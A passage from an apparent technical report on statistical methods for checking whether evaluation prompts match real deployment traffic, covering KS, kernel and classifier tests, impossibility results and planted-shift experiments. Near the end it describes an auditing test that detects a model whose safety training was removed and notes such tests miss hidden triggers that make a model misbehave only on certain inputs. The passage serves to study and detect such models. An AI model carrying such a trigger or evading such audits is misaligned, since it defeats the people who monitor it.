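Rather than testing projections, the auditor could define a single KS distance for all the features together. With one feature, comparing the shares at or below each value gives the same distance as comparing the shares above it, because the two add up to 1. With two features, each point divides the plane into four quadrants, and the auditor could compare the shares in any of them. *Validation of Bayesian posterior distributions using a multidimensional Kolmogorov–Smirnov test* (2014) notes that with $d$ features there are $2^d-1$ independent shares around each point, so the complexity grows exponentially with $d$.

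*Efficient and Stable Multi-Dimensional Kolmogorov-Smirnov Distance* (Jacobs and Phillips, 2025) compares the main definitions. Bickel's version compares the shares of evaluation and traffic prompts that are at or below a point on every feature, and takes the largest gap over all points. For the two normal features, this distance is 0.18, because 25% of evaluation prompts and 43% of traffic prompts are below the median on both. Peacock's version compares the shares in every quadrant around each point. Fasano and Franceschini proposed a shortcut that uses only the observed data points as corners of the quadrants.

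Bickel's distance depends on the direction in which the auditor measures each feature. Suppose no evaluation prompt contains a typo or slang, while half of traffic prompts contain a typo but no slang and the other half contain slang but no typo. If the features are "has a typo" and "has slang", the distance is 1, because all evaluation prompts and no traffic prompts score zero on both. If the auditor records "free of typos" and "free of slang" instead, the distance is 0.5. Peacock's version avoids this by taking the largest gap across all quadrants. Jacobs and Phillips consider that unnecessary and prefer Bickel's, which is still a valid distance and is zero only when the distributions are the same. They reject Fasano and Franceschini's shortcut because adding or removing one data point can change the result substantially.

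The p-value is also harder to calculate than with a single feature, because the statistic's distribution depends on how the features are related, even when the two populations are identical. The auditor can get a valid p-value by shuffling whole prompts between the two samples, but has to recalculate the distance for every shuffle.

As features are added, computing Bickel's distance becomes impractical before collecting enough prompts does. Jacobs and Phillips prove that the number of prompts needed to estimate the distance to a given accuracy grows only in proportion to the number of features, although they cite a survey that says the growth is exponential. They also give fast approximate algorithms for up to four features. For five or more, a similarly fast algorithm would contradict a widely held conjecture in computer science. Checking every possible corner for five features and 100,500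 prompts could take around $10^{25}$ comparisons, and an embedding has hundreds of features.

### Kernel tests

Kernel tests avoid quadrants by comparing pairs of prompts. A kernel is a function that gives each pair a similarity score. The Gaussian kernel,

$$k(x,y)=e^{-\lVert x-y\rVert^2/2\gamma^2},$$

is 1 for identical embeddings and approaches 0 as the distance between them grows, with the width $\gamma$ controlling how quickly it falls. The maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, compares similarity within and between the populations. If $X$ and $X'$ are independent evaluation prompts and $Y$ and $Y'$ are independent traffic prompts, then

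$$\text{MMD}^2=E\,k(X,X')+E\,k(Y,Y')-2E\,k(X,Y).$$

The maximum mean discrepancy with a Gaussian kernel is zero only if the joint distributions are identical. The p-value usually comes from shuffling prompts between the two groups. The energy distance is a closely related measure that uses ordinary distances instead of similarity scores.

For the two normal features, a test based on the MMD would almost certainly detect the difference between the evaluation and traffic. With $\gamma^2=2$, the average similarity is 0.50 within the evaluation, 0.56 within traffic and 0.51 between them, so MMD² is 0.034. If the populations were identical, the estimate of MMD² in the running example would have a standard deviation of only about 0.0006.

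Suppose those two features are part of a 768-dimensional embedding whose other features are independent and have the same standard normal distribution in both populations. With $\gamma$ set to the typical distance between prompts, which is the usual choice, MMD² falls to about 0.0000002. This is about 1/150 of its standard deviation under the null hypothesis, so the test's rejection rate would barely exceed its false-alarm rate. Reaching 80% power would take roughly 370,000 prompts in each sample. The 766 matching features add so much random variation to the distances that the changed pair has almost no effect. If the 768 features instead formed 384 pairs and every pair changed in the same way, the auditor would have a more than 50% chance of detecting the difference with 500 evaluation prompts.

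*On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues, 2014) shows that this loss of power is easy to overlook. Some earlier simulations shifted every feature, so each new dimension added evidence of a difference. Reddi and colleagues instead kept the Kullback–Leibler divergence constant. This divergence measures how much information an observation provides for telling two distributions apart. For example, they shifted the mean of one feature and then added features that were the same in both populations. Power fell with dimension for every kernel width they tried. The error in estimating MMD² did not grow, but the true value shrank towards zero, so it was harder to detect. They relied on simulations and approximate formulas, and left a complete formal treatment to future work.

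Zhu and Shao later studied the case where the number of features grows much faster than the number of observations and the features are only weakly dependent. They proved that the Gaussian-kernel MMD and the ordinary energy distance then detect mainly differences in the features' means and total variance. A variant that adds up the distances on each feature can detect other differences between marginal distributions. If all the marginal distributions match, none of these tests has power that approaches 1. If the joint distribution of every pair of features also matches, their power is no higher than the false-alarm rate. So in very high dimensions, a kernel test may detect few differences that separate tests on each feature would miss.

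The running example doesn't meet those conditions, because it has far more prompts than features. Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Kernel Two-Sample Tests in High Dimension*, cover a wider range of cases by letting the total sample size $N$ and the number of features $p$ grow together. They assume neither sample becomes a negligible share of the total.

| Growth of the sample size | Differences that the MMD mainly detects |
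|---|---|
| Slower than $p^{1/2}$ | Means and total variance |
| Slower than $p^{3/2}$ | Means and covariances |
| Slower than $p^{7/2}$ | The first four moments |

For 768 features, these powers are about 28, 21,000 and 13 billion. They describe rates of growth, not cut-offs, so 1,000 prompts on each side would not guarantee that the test detects a difference in covariances. When only the covariances differ, the test's statistical power depends on the sum of squared differences between all entries of the two covariance matrices. A large change in the covariance of one pair of features can therefore be harder to detect than small changes in many pairs. Detecting mismatches beyond the first few moments requires a number of prompts that grows very quickly with the number of features.

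### Classifier tests

A classifier test searches for differences automatically. In the version Rabanser and colleagues describe, the auditor trains a classifier on half of each sample to distinguish evaluation prompts from traffic, then measures its accuracy on the other half. If the populations are identical, the classifier can do no better than guess.

With 500 evaluation prompts and 100,000 from traffic, a classifier that always answered "traffic" would be right 99.5% of the time. The auditor could instead use 500 prompts from each side, half for training and half for testing. Test accuracy above about 54% would be significant. Testing on separate prompts is essential because, with 768 features and 500 training prompts, even a simple linear classifier can almost always separate the two groups of training prompts perfectly, whether or not the populations differ.

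The auditor can also keep all the traffic by running a KS test on the classifier's scores for prompts held out of training. With 250 evaluation prompts and 50,000 traffic prompts held out, the threshold is 0.086. This is a single test, so it needs no Bonferroni correction. If the classifier were ideal, the KS distance of its scores would equal the total variation distance between the populations.

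Real classifiers can do much worse than the best possible one. For the two normal features, the best possible classifier would be right at least 75% of the time on equal numbers of evaluation and traffic prompts. Logistic regression, which relies on a weighted sum of the features, would do no better than chance given enough training data, because the features' means are the same in both populations. The auditor would need a classifier that can also use combinations of features, and enough training prompts for it to learn which combinations matter.

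Even an ideal classifier can miss rare differences. If 6% of traffic is of a kind missing from the evaluation and everything else matches, the classifier's accuracy is at most 53%, which is below the 54% needed to reject. Rabanser and colleagues do not prove how the power of classifier tests changes with dimension. In practice, power depends on the classifier and its training data, so a non-rejection may mean only that this classifier missed a difference that another classifier, or the model under evaluation, could detect.

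## Whether a match of whole prompts can be certified

An auditor who tests particular features, projections or classifiers may always have left out the one that matters. An upper bound on the total variation distance between evaluation prompts and deployment traffic would remove that worry, because this distance covers every event at once. If the model fails on a prompt $x$ with the same probability $h(x)$ in both settings, then

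$$|r_P-r_Q|\le \mathrm{TV}(P,Q),$$

whatever $h$ looks like. With an upper bound of 0.02, the two failure rates could differ by at most two percentage points, even if failures depended on a property of prompts that nobody had thought to measure.

### Why the upper bound is almost always 1

Hore and Barber (2026), in *Distribution-free certificate of similarity between distributions with blurred total variation distance*, prove that for continuous data no useful bound of this kind exists without assumptions about the populations. Their result covers any procedure that computes an upper bound from two samples and whose bound is valid with probability at least $1-\alpha$ for every pair of populations. If no value has positive probability in both populations, the procedure must return exactly 1 with probability at least $1-\alpha$. This is true for any sample size and any number of features,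 even if the two populations are identical. At 95% confidence, an auditor could do as well by ignoring the data and reporting 1 with probability 95% and 0 otherwise.

The proof relies on a second evaluation population that the auditor cannot tell apart from the real one. Suppose the evaluation prompts have some continuous feature with distribution $Q$. The second population consists of random draws from a fixed list of a billion values sampled from $Q$. Its values are always on the list, while a value from traffic has probability 0 of being on the list because traffic has a continuous distribution. The total variation distance between the second population and traffic is therefore 1, so a valid 95% bound must equal 1 for at least 95% of samples from the second population.

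But 500 draws from the list look just like 500 draws from $Q$ unless the same entry comes up twice. The probability of that is at most

$$\frac{500\times 499}{2\times 10^9}\approx 0.0001.$$

So the bound must also equal 1 for at least 94.98% of samples from $Q$. A longer list brings this figure as close to 95% as one likes. The argument also holds when $Q$ is the same as the traffic distribution.

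*A complete characterization of testable hypotheses* (Larsson, Ramdas and Ruf, 2026) works out in general when a test can do better than guessing, and one of its examples is a smaller version of this problem. One population always produces the same unknown number between 0 and 1, while the other produces numbers spread evenly over that range. The total variation distance is 1, yet no test can separate the two from a single observation. Two observations allow a perfect test, because only the first population repeats a number. Repeats would also expose the list of a billion values, but the auditor would need about 37,000 draws for an even chance of seeing one, and for any given sample size the theorem allows a list long enough to make repeats unlikely.

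### Lower bounds and the KS distance

Showing that two populations differ is much easier. The total variation distance is at least the difference in the probability of any one event, so the auditor can pick an event, estimate how much its probability differs between the two populations, and subtract a margin of error to get a lower bound on the distance. *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance* (Michel and Näf, 2020) does this with a classifier's score, using events of the form "the score is above $t$".

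In their example, the clean population has 12 independent normal features, and the contaminated population is the same except that 1% of its observations come from a shifted distribution. They trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, and applied it to 10,000 draws from each population. With the usual cutoff of 0.5, the forest classified 4,850 draws from the contaminated population and 4,879 from the clean one as contaminated, giving a p-value of 0.65. With a cutoff of 0.7, the counts were 75 and 13, and the p-value was 0.0009. If the auditor had fixed that cutoff in advance, the 95% lower bound on the distance between the populations would be about 0.005, roughly half the true distance. Michel and Näf also provide a bound that remains valid when the cutoff is chosen from the data.

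The KS distance is the largest difference over events of the form "the feature is at or below $x$", so it too is a lower bound on total variation. The auditor can still put an upper bound on the KS distance itself without contradicting the theorem. Swapping $Q$ for the list of a billion values raises the total variation distance from traffic to 1, but an event has to pick out a billion separate points to detect the swap, and events of the form "at or below $x$" cannot do that. By the DKW inequality, the list's cumulative curve stays within 0.00005 of $Q$'s with 95% confidence.

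The bound applies only to the KS distance. In the running example, Hoeffding's inequality limited that distance to 0.095, but the total variation distance could still be anything up to 1.

### Prompts as a finite set of possibilities

Strictly speaking, the theorem does not apply to identical populations of prompts. Text is discrete, so every prompt that users can send has some positive probability, and two identical populations contain the same prompts. The same is true of embeddings, which look continuous but take only one value for each prompt. If there are $K$ possible prompts, the auditor can in principle estimate the probability of each one, but the number of samples required makes this difficult.

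Canonne, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing*, give that number up to constant and logarithmic factors. They measure distance on a scale that is twice the total variation distance. To tell identical populations from ones at least $\varepsilon_2$ apart, a test needs about

$$\max\left\{\frac{\sqrt K}{\varepsilon_2^2},\ \frac{K^{2/3}}{\varepsilon_2^{4/3}}\right\}$$

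samples. Such a test could serve as a certificate, since it would rarely pass populations that are far apart. But it is only sure to pass populations that are exactly the same, and test-writers and users never match exactly. An auditor would want a tolerant test, which also reliably passes populations no more than $\varepsilon_1$ apart. This adds at least about

$$\frac{K}{\log K}\,\max(\rho,\rho^2)$$

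samples, where $\rho$ is $\varepsilon_1$ divided by the square of $\varepsilon_2$.

The table applies these formulas to a total variation distance of 0.05, leaving out the unknown constants. The tolerant test in the last column must also accept populations up to 0.025 apart.

| Possible prompts | Samples to tell identical from 0.05 apart | Samples to tell 0.025 from 0.05 apart |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 200,000 | 2 million |
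| 1 billion | 20 million | 1.2 billion |
| 1 trillion | 2 billion | 900 billion |

The tolerant test needs about as many samples as there are possible prompts. A billion possible prompts is also a very low figure for language, since ten words from a vocabulary of 10,000 can form $10^{40}$ sequences, although few of them make sense. With 500 evaluation prompts, even the easier task is feasible only for about 25 possibilities, which might be enough for a list of topics.

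The reason becomes clear from the method in Batu, Fortnow and colleagues (2010), in *Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions*, which counts repeats. If $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the probabilities of prompt $i$ in the two populations, then

$$\sum_i (p_i-q_i)^2=\sum_i p_i^2+\sum_i q_i^2-2\sum_i p_iq_i.$$

The first two terms on the right are the probabilities that two prompts from the same population are identical, and $\sum_i p_iq_i$ is the probability that a prompt from one population is identical to a prompt from the other. If the populations are the same, repeats are as common between the samples as within them. *Collision-based Testers are Optimal for Uniformity and Closeness* (2016) shows that tests of this type need no more samples than the best possible test, up to a constant factor.

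When almost every prompt is unique, two samples will rarely share a prompt, even if they come from the same distribution. Suppose the evaluation and traffic both draw uniformly from the same billion prompts. Among the auditor's 500 × 100,000 = 50 million pairs, the expected number of matches is 0.05, and about 95% of the time there would be none. If the two populations had no prompts in common, there would never be any. The auditor would therefore usually see no shared prompts whether the total variation distance was 0 or 1.

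The sum of squared differences is easy to estimate, and the number of samples required doesn't depend on $K$. But Batu and colleagues point out that the sum can be tiny even when the two populations don't overlap at all. For two separate sets of a billion equally likely prompts each, it is 0.000000002.

Some real prompts do recur, such as greetings and popular templates. Batu and colleagues' full algorithm compares the frequencies of common items directly and uses repeats only for the rest. An auditor could do the same and find that the common prompts match, but if those prompts make up 10% of both populations, the total variation distance could still be as high as 0.9.

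Canonne, Scarlett and colleagues (2026) write in *Entropy Equivalence Testing* that the sample sizes "can remain prohibitively large", and better algorithms can reduce them by no more than a constant factor. They describe two ways around this: assuming some structure in the data or choosing a less strict distance.

For example, suppose the auditor describes each prompt by 100 yes-or-no features, which have about $10^{30}$ possible combinations. Suppose also that the features have the structure of a Bayesian network, in which each one depends directly on only a few others. The number of prompts that their algorithm needs then grows roughly with the square of the number of features. For a total variation distance of 0.1, that is still around 100 million prompts, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. The certificate would also cover only those 100 features, and would be valid only if they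 did have this structure.

### Blurring both populations

Hore and Barber choose a more forgiving distance. They add random noise to every observation in both populations and take the total variation distance between the results. If $X$ is an evaluation prompt's embedding, $Y$ a traffic prompt's embedding, and $\xi$ and $\xi'$ are independent standard normal noise, the blurred total variation distance is

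$$\mathrm{TV}_\sigma(P,Q)=\mathrm{TV}(X+\sigma\xi,\ Y+\sigma\xi').$$

The noise level $\sigma$ sets the resolution of the blurred distance. With normal noise, this distance is zero only if the populations are identical. It approaches the ordinary total variation distance as $\sigma$ shrinks to zero and falls steadily towards zero as $\sigma$ grows.

Blurring removes the obstacle in the impossibility proof. Once the noise is wide enough to fill the gaps between the billion listed values, the blurred list is almost indistinguishable from the blurred population. Hore and Barber can then give an upper bound that is valid for any populations and any sample sizes:

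$$\mathrm{TV}_\sigma(P,Q)\le \mathrm{TV}_\sigma(\hat P,\hat Q)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2}\left(\frac1n+\frac1m\right)}.$$

Here $\hat P$ and $\hat Q$ are the two samples, each treated as a population. The square root is the same as the allowance from Hoeffding's inequality for the KS distance, which is 0.055 in the running example. Even if the blurred samples were identical, the auditor would therefore need more than 600 evaluation prompts to certify a blurred distance below 0.05.

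The distance between the samples tends to overstate the distance between the populations. At low noise levels, the sample distance can be close to 1 even when the populations are the same. The auditor also has to choose the noise level $\sigma$ without looking at the data. Hore and Barber give a version that is valid for every noise level at once, but it raises the allowance in the running example from 0.055 to about 0.098.

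Blurring hides differences much finer than $\sigma$. Suppose all evaluation prompts share one embedding, all traffic prompts share another, and the two are $0.2\sigma$ apart. The ordinary total variation distance is 1, but the blurred distance is 0.08. The blurred distance therefore limits the error in a forecast only if the failure rate varies smoothly at the scale of the noise. Language models' failure rates don't always vary so smoothly. For example, the two paraphrases that carried such different risks for Phi-4 would probably have similar embeddings.

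Blurring also works less well as the number of features grows. Suppose all embeddings have a length of at most 1. For populations spread fairly evenly over this space, Hore and Barber prove that any valid upper bound is close to 1, with probability close to $1-\alpha$, unless the noise exceeds a certain level. When the number of features is large compared with the logarithm of the smaller sample size, that level is a constant times

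$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\log n}}.$$

For 500 prompts, the fraction is 0.4, and because it depends on the logarithm of the number of prompts, 50,000 prompts would lower it only to 0.3. Very high noise also makes the certificate worthless, because the blurred distance between any two populations in this space is at most $0.8/\sigma$. With $\sigma=16$, the auditor could certify a distance of 0.05 without reading any prompts. The range of useful noise levels between these extremes is wide for a handful of features and narrow for hundreds.

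Real embeddings may not be spread evenly. If they all lie in a subspace with $k$ dimensions, the blurred distance is the same as if there were only $k$ features, and the auditor doesn't need to know which subspace. If they only lie near such a subspace, the error is at most the sum of the two populations' average distances from it, divided by $2.5\sigma$. With average distances of 0.05 each and $\sigma=0.5$, the error could be as large as 0.08, which is more than many auditors could accept.

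Hore and Barber illustrate this with samples of 200 from two normal populations with 20 features. The blurred distance between the samples clearly distinguished identical populations from different ones when nearly all the variation was along one direction, but it was almost the same for both when the variation was similar in every direction. They leave open whether such bounds will be useful for modern problems such as judging the output of generative models.

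### Kernel equivalence tests

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is another forgiving distance. Liu and Gandy propose equivalence tests that certify a match only if the data rule out an MMD of $\theta$ or more. The tests can do this without strong assumptions because the kernel compares prompts by their similarity and doesn't depend on exact repeats. For example, the list of a billion values would typically have an MMD of at most about 0.00003 from the population that produced it.

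They develop two versions for comparing two samples. One assumes that the squared MMD between the samples is approximately normally distributed when the populations differ. The auditor certifies a match if this estimate is far enough below $\theta^2$ relative to its estimated standard error. But the normal approximation becomes inaccurate as the MMD approaches zero, and the usual estimate of the standard error can be too small.

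The other version relies on the triangle inequality. The MMD between the populations is at most the MMD between the samples plus the MMD between each sample and its own population. Liu and Gandy estimate how large the last two can be with a bootstrap, which repeatedly redraws each sample from itself. If $\eta$ is the 95th percentile of their sum, the auditor certifies a match when

$$\mathrm{MMD}(\hat P,\hat Q)+\eta<\theta.$$

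This is more cautious because it assumes the sampling errors always work against the auditor. It has the same structure as the KS distance bound that adds a DKW allowance for each sample.

Liu and Gandy tested both approaches in simulations, with 100 repetitions of each experiment and a nominal false-certification rate of 5%. They began with normal populations that differed only in their means. When the true distance was at the margin, the normal approximation certified a match too often, especially for small margins. The bootstrap controlled false certifications but had less power. Most of these experiments used a related measure that compares one sample with a known distribution. Nobody has such a distribution for user prompts, but the two-sample versions behaved similarly.

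They also compared images of handwritten digits, each described by 784 numbers, about as many as a typical prompt embedding has. One population contained only 1s, and the other mixed 1s and 3s. The normal approximation again certified too many mismatched populations, while the bootstrap did not. When both populations contained only 1s, the bootstrap certified a match nearly every time. The bootstrap is therefore the better choice for an auditor who wants to avoid false certificates, although its guarantee holds only in the limit of large samples.

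For the digits, Liu and Gandy derived the margin from a target power of 80%. For the auditor, such a margin could hide a large mismatch. Suppose the kernel's width equals the typical distance between prompts, so that two ordinary prompts have a similarity of about 0.61. With 500 evaluation prompts and 100,000 from traffic, the margin would be about 0.06. Now suppose the evaluation omits a kind of prompt that makes up a share $\varepsilon$ of traffic. Two prompts of this kind have an average similarity of 0.75, but their similarity to other prompts is the usual 0.61. The MMD between evaluation and traffic is then

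$$\varepsilon\sqrt{0.75+0.61-2\times0.61}\approx 0.37\,\varepsilon.$$

The MMD would not reach the margin until the missing prompts made up 16% of traffic. With the same margin and many more prompts, the test would almost always certify an evaluation that left out 10% of traffic.

A margin based on failure rates would be more meaningful. For a failure-rate function $h$ that is smooth enough for the kernel,

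$$|r_P-r_Q|\le \lVert h\rVert\,\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q),$$

where the norm $\lVert h\rVert$ is larger the more sharply the failure rate varies between similar prompts. It plays the same part as the total rise and fall of the failure-rate curve did for prompt length, but it is much harder to estimate for hundreds of features. With a Gaussian kernel, no finite value works if the failure rate jumps abruptly. Liu and Gandy acknowledge that their margin still needs a more intuitive interpretation, and contrast it with drug trials, where regulators can define equivalence by explicit biological criteria. An evaluator would need a comparable criterion for prompts, and deriving one from failure rates requires graded responses to many similar prompts.

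## Experiments with planted shifts

Calculating a test's power requires a mathematical description of how two populations differ, which is rarely available for real collections of images or texts. Researchers can instead measure power by drawing two samples from the same source, altering one in a known way, and counting how often a test rejects. Because the populations differ by construction, every non-rejection is a false negative.

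### Shifts in images

*Failing Loudly*, an influential study by Rabanser and colleagues from 2018 and 2019, planted shifts in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, each with ten classes. The researchers compared 10,000 unaltered images from each collection with between 10 and 10,000 test images. They altered the test sets by adding random noise, rotating and zooming the images, removing images of one class, or making adversarial changes, which are small alterations designed to make a classifier err. The alterations typically affected 10%, 50% or all of the images concerned, and the researchers repeated each experiment on five random splits of the data.

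Their best method used a classifier they had already trained to recognise the ten classes. For each image, the classifier outputs a probability for each class. They ran a KS test on each class's probabilities and applied the Bonferroni correction. The table shows how often this method detected a shift.

| Test images | All shifts | Shifts affecting 10% of images | One class thinned out or removed | Weakest noise |
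|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 47% | 25% | 7% | 3% |
| 500 | 65% | 44% | 33% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 70% | 54% | 40% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 79% | 66% | 70% | 10% |

Anyone who treated non-rejection as a match would have been wrong in 53% of the comparisons with 100 test images, 35% of those with 500 (the size of the auditor's evaluation suite), and 21% of those with 10,000. Even with 10,000 images, the weakest noise went undetected 90% of the time, barely better than the 95% expected from a test that rejects at random 5% of the time. The figures for single types of shift are rough because each comes from only about 30 runs, and the overall averages depend on which shifts the researchers included.

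Removing a class is the alteration most like an evaluation that lacks a kind of prompt, and the thresholds from the earlier sections explain its results well. Each class makes up about a tenth of the images. If the classifier is nearly perfect, the KS distance on the removed class's probability is 0.10 when the whole class is removed, 0.047 when half is removed and 0.009 when a tenth is removed. With ten features and 10,000 unaltered images, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.124 for 200 test images, 0.079 for 500 and 0.024 for 10,000. The method should therefore detect none of the three removals with 200 images, only the complete removal with 500, and the complete and half removals with 10,000. This implies detection rates of about zero, a third and two-thirds. The measured rates were 7%, 33% and 70%.

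The choice of features can matter more than the number of images. In *MAGDiff*, Arnal, Hensel and colleagues (2024) kept the KS tests and the Bonferroni correction but replaced the classifier's ten outputs with ten numbers from inside it. Each number measures how far an image's activity pattern in one layer is from the average pattern for a class. Across their experiments, average power rose from 24.7% to 40.7% with 100 images and from 59.2% to 80.4% with 1,000. The difference was largest for blurred digits. With 100 images, half of them heavily blurred, the new features led to a rejection in 92.4% of runs and the classifier's outputs in only 5.3%, so an auditor who used the outputs would almost always have missed the shift.

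Using both sets of features together gave unimpressive results, which Arnal and colleagues attribute to the stricter Bonferroni threshold. In *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2022) found that KS tests on a classifier's outputs also work well on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, but a detector they built around the classifier's confidence was more powerful overall.

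### Detected shifts and harmful shifts

A shift matters to an evaluator only if it changes the failure rate. Rabanser and colleagues found that detecting a shift was a poor indicator of whether an image classifier's accuracy had changed.

Two of the shifts the researchers detected were harmless. In one, they used COIL-100, a set of photographs of 100 objects from all sides, to train a classifier on views from 0 to 175 degrees and test it on views from 180 to 355 degrees. The tests clearly distinguished the two sets, but the classifier was just as accurate on the new views. When the researchers shuffled all the angles together before splitting the data, the tests correctly found no difference.

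The other harmless shift the tests detected was already present in MNIST's official split into training and test images, which researchers had generally assumed was random. Many of the most unusual test images showed the digit 6, and a KS comparison of the sixes in the two sets gave a p-value of $2.7\times10^{-10}$, far below the Bonferroni threshold of $6.3\times10^{-5}$. The sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right. The difference is hard to see and did not reduce the classifier's accuracy.

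The method also missed harmful shifts. It failed to detect adversarial changes, which are designed to cause errors, in 57% of runs with 100 test images and 17% with 1,000. The digit classifier became less accurate as a moderate combination of rotation, movement and zoom was applied to more of the images. Across both datasets, the method missed this combination in 33% of runs with 100 images and 10% with 1,000.

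To tell harmful shifts from harmless ones, Rabanser and colleagues trained a second classifier to distinguish altered from unaltered data. They then measured the original classifier's accuracy on the images that the second most confidently classified as altered. This requires correct labels for only a hundredth to a thousandth of the full sample. An auditor could do something similar by grading the model's responses to the user prompts that look least like the evaluation. A high failure rate would show that the mismatch matters, but a low rate would be less informative because the model might fail on user prompts that a classifier can't easily distinguish from the evaluation.

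Performance can also drop sharply when the KS distance is small. In *Using Kolmogorov-Smirnov Distance for Measuring Distribution Shift in Machine Learning*, Tonguz and Taschin (2025) studied an AI system that controls the traffic lights at a junction in Utah. They trained it in simulation on vehicle counts from 7 to 8 am and tested it on other hours of the same day.

| Hour | KS distance from training hour | Average travel time |
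|---|---|---|
| 7–8 am | 0 | 74 seconds |
| 9–10 am | 0.032 | 221 seconds |
| 2–3 pm | 0.067 | 315 seconds |
| 5–6 pm | 0.069 | 635 seconds |

The two afternoon hours are almost equally far from the training hour, but travel times in the second are twice as long. The distance measures only how vehicles divide among the junction's eight traffic movements, and the number of vehicles, which it doesn't measure, also changed. To separate the two effects, Tonguz and Taschin simulated 91 combinations of distribution and volume. On average, increasing the distance by 0.02 raised travel times by 42%. They suggest that a road authority could stop using the system at a distance of 0.04, where travel times roughly double.

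An evaluator needs an equivalence margin like this one, based on measured harm. The numbers do not apply to prompts, since a language model's failure rate may not respond to a shift the way queues of cars do. Tonguz and Taschin's formula also compares the share of each movement separately instead of cumulative shares, so it isn't the standard KS distance. But 0.02 and 0.04 are both below the auditor's threshold of 0.061. If a model were as sensitive to shifts as the traffic lights, 500 evaluation prompts would be too few to reliably detect a shift that doubled its failure rate.

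### Shifts in text

In *Measuring Distributional Shifts in Text*, Gupta, Rastegarpanah and colleagues (2023) planted shifts by changing the share of newsgroup posts on particular topics, or of online comments that mention particular groups of people. They sorted the texts' embeddings into ten clusters and measured how much the clusters' shares changed. Of the six kinds of embedding they tested, Word2Vec, an older one, was consistently insensitive to the shifts, while three more recent ones performed well. Using more than about 256 coordinates helped little, even for an embedding with 1,536. Gupta and colleagues did not use KS tests or report detection rates, but their results suggest that the choice of embedding matters as much for text as the choice of features does for images.

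Several of these researchers work for Fiddler AI, which sells the method as part of its monitoring software. They also describe its use on 1.3 million search queries that users typed into an online design service over two and a half months. The measured shift jumped in the fifth week and stayed high. Most of the increase came from one cluster of gibberish and non-English queries, because the data pipeline had begun to process such queries differently. A company that supplies prompts to an auditor could cause the same kind of false mismatch by changing how it filters or stores them.

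*Detecting covariate drift in text data using document embeddings and dimensionality reduction* (2023) applied KS tests to embeddings and reports that they detected every planted shift. But for one of the embeddings, the average p-value was 0.05 even when there was no shift. A valid p-value averages about 0.5 in that case, so this test must have raised far too many false alarms. The kernel test was worse, with an average p-value of 0.00. A detection rate is therefore hard to interpret without the false-alarm rate on unaltered data.

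More detailed evidence comes from tests on model-written text. In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) wanted to help software developers notice when a company silently replaces the model behind its service. They had five OpenAI models write fictional reviews, news stories and tweets, and computed features such as word count, sentiment and reading ease for each text. KS tests on perplexity found no significant difference in any of five comparisons between two halves of the same model's output, but found one in all four comparisons between different models.

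They then planted smaller changes. They started with text from one model, replaced a fixed percentage of it at each step with text from that model's successor, and tested each collection against the next. Each collection had 11,000 texts. The table shows the share of pairs for which the test rejected the null hypothesis.

| Feature | 10% replaced | 5% replaced | 3% replaced | 2% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
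| Word count | 100% | 100% | 97% | 0% |
| Sentiment | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Embedding, reduced to one number | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reading ease | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All features with Bonferroni correction | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The test on word count worked best, and the test on reading ease never detected even a 10% change. Combining all the features reduced sensitivity somewhat. The corrected tests missed the 3% change that the test on word count alone nearly always detected.

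The sudden fall from 97% to 0% is suspicious, since power normally declines gradually and even identical populations should give about 5% rejections. It probably happened because the collections in each pair shared most of their texts. When Dima and colleagues replaced 1% of 22,000 texts, $D$ for perplexity was 0.003 and the p-value was 1.000. Independent samples of that size would have an average $D$ of about 0.008 even if drawn from the same population. Sharing texts removes most of the chance variation, so the test rejects almost always or almost never, depending on whether the true distance is above the threshold.

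Because of this, the table reflects the true distances well but is unreliable for estimating power. If a share $\varepsilon$ of texts changes, the KS distance between the collections is $\varepsilon$ times the KS distance between the two models. For perplexity, the distance between the models was 0.365, so replacing 4% of the texts should give 0.0146, and the observed value was 0.015. For word count, the pattern of rejections implies a distance of about 0.65 between the models. With independent samples of 11,000, Massey's bound would then give a power of at least 57% for a 3% change and 21% for a 2% change, instead of 97% and 0%.

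Dima and colleagues say that the tests that did not reject the null hypothesis correctly accepted it, and in those cases the texts did come from the same model. But the p-value of 1.000 came from comparing two collections that differed by construction.

### Repeated testing

*One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023), a survey of methods for monitoring changing data, describes the usual procedure, which compares an earlier window of data with a recent one using a KS test on each feature. A company that monitors its traffic will run this test many times, and each run can raise a false alarm. For a simple comparison of means, testing at the 5% level after each of 100 equal batches of accumulating data gives at least one false alarm about 37% of the time.

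Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, measured how often repeated KS tests raise false alarms. They generated two sets of responses from the same model, scored them for toxicity, and ran the test after every 25 prompts until they reached 4,000, for up to 160 tests per run. They did 24 runs for each of three models. The false-alarm rates were 8.3%, 0% and 8.3%, compared with 4.2%, 0% and 0% for their own test, which accounts for repeated testing.

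Those percentages amount to four false alarms in 72 runs compared with one, which is too few to measure the inflation. The experiment may also understate it, because both sets of responses came from the same prompts, and a prompt that produces one toxic response often produces another. The two sets of scores therefore probably differ less than independent samples would.

The test by Richter and colleagues works like a series of bets. An imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and, before each batch, bets on how the two models' scores will differ. If the models behave identically, no strategy makes a profit on average, and the chance that the gambler ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20. The auditor rejects the hypothesis that the models behave identically when the gambler reaches 20 units, so the false-alarm rate stays at or below 5% however often the auditor looks and whenever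 the test stops.

The test was also sensitive to real changes. Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from a Llama 3 model in stages, and with up to 2,000 prompts the test detected even the least altered version almost 80% of the time. They warn that the test is not designed to find very isolated changes, such as a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave only on particular inputs. A version with a tolerance ignores differences below a chosen size, but its null hypothesis is still that the two distributions are close, so failing to reject it doesn't show that they match.

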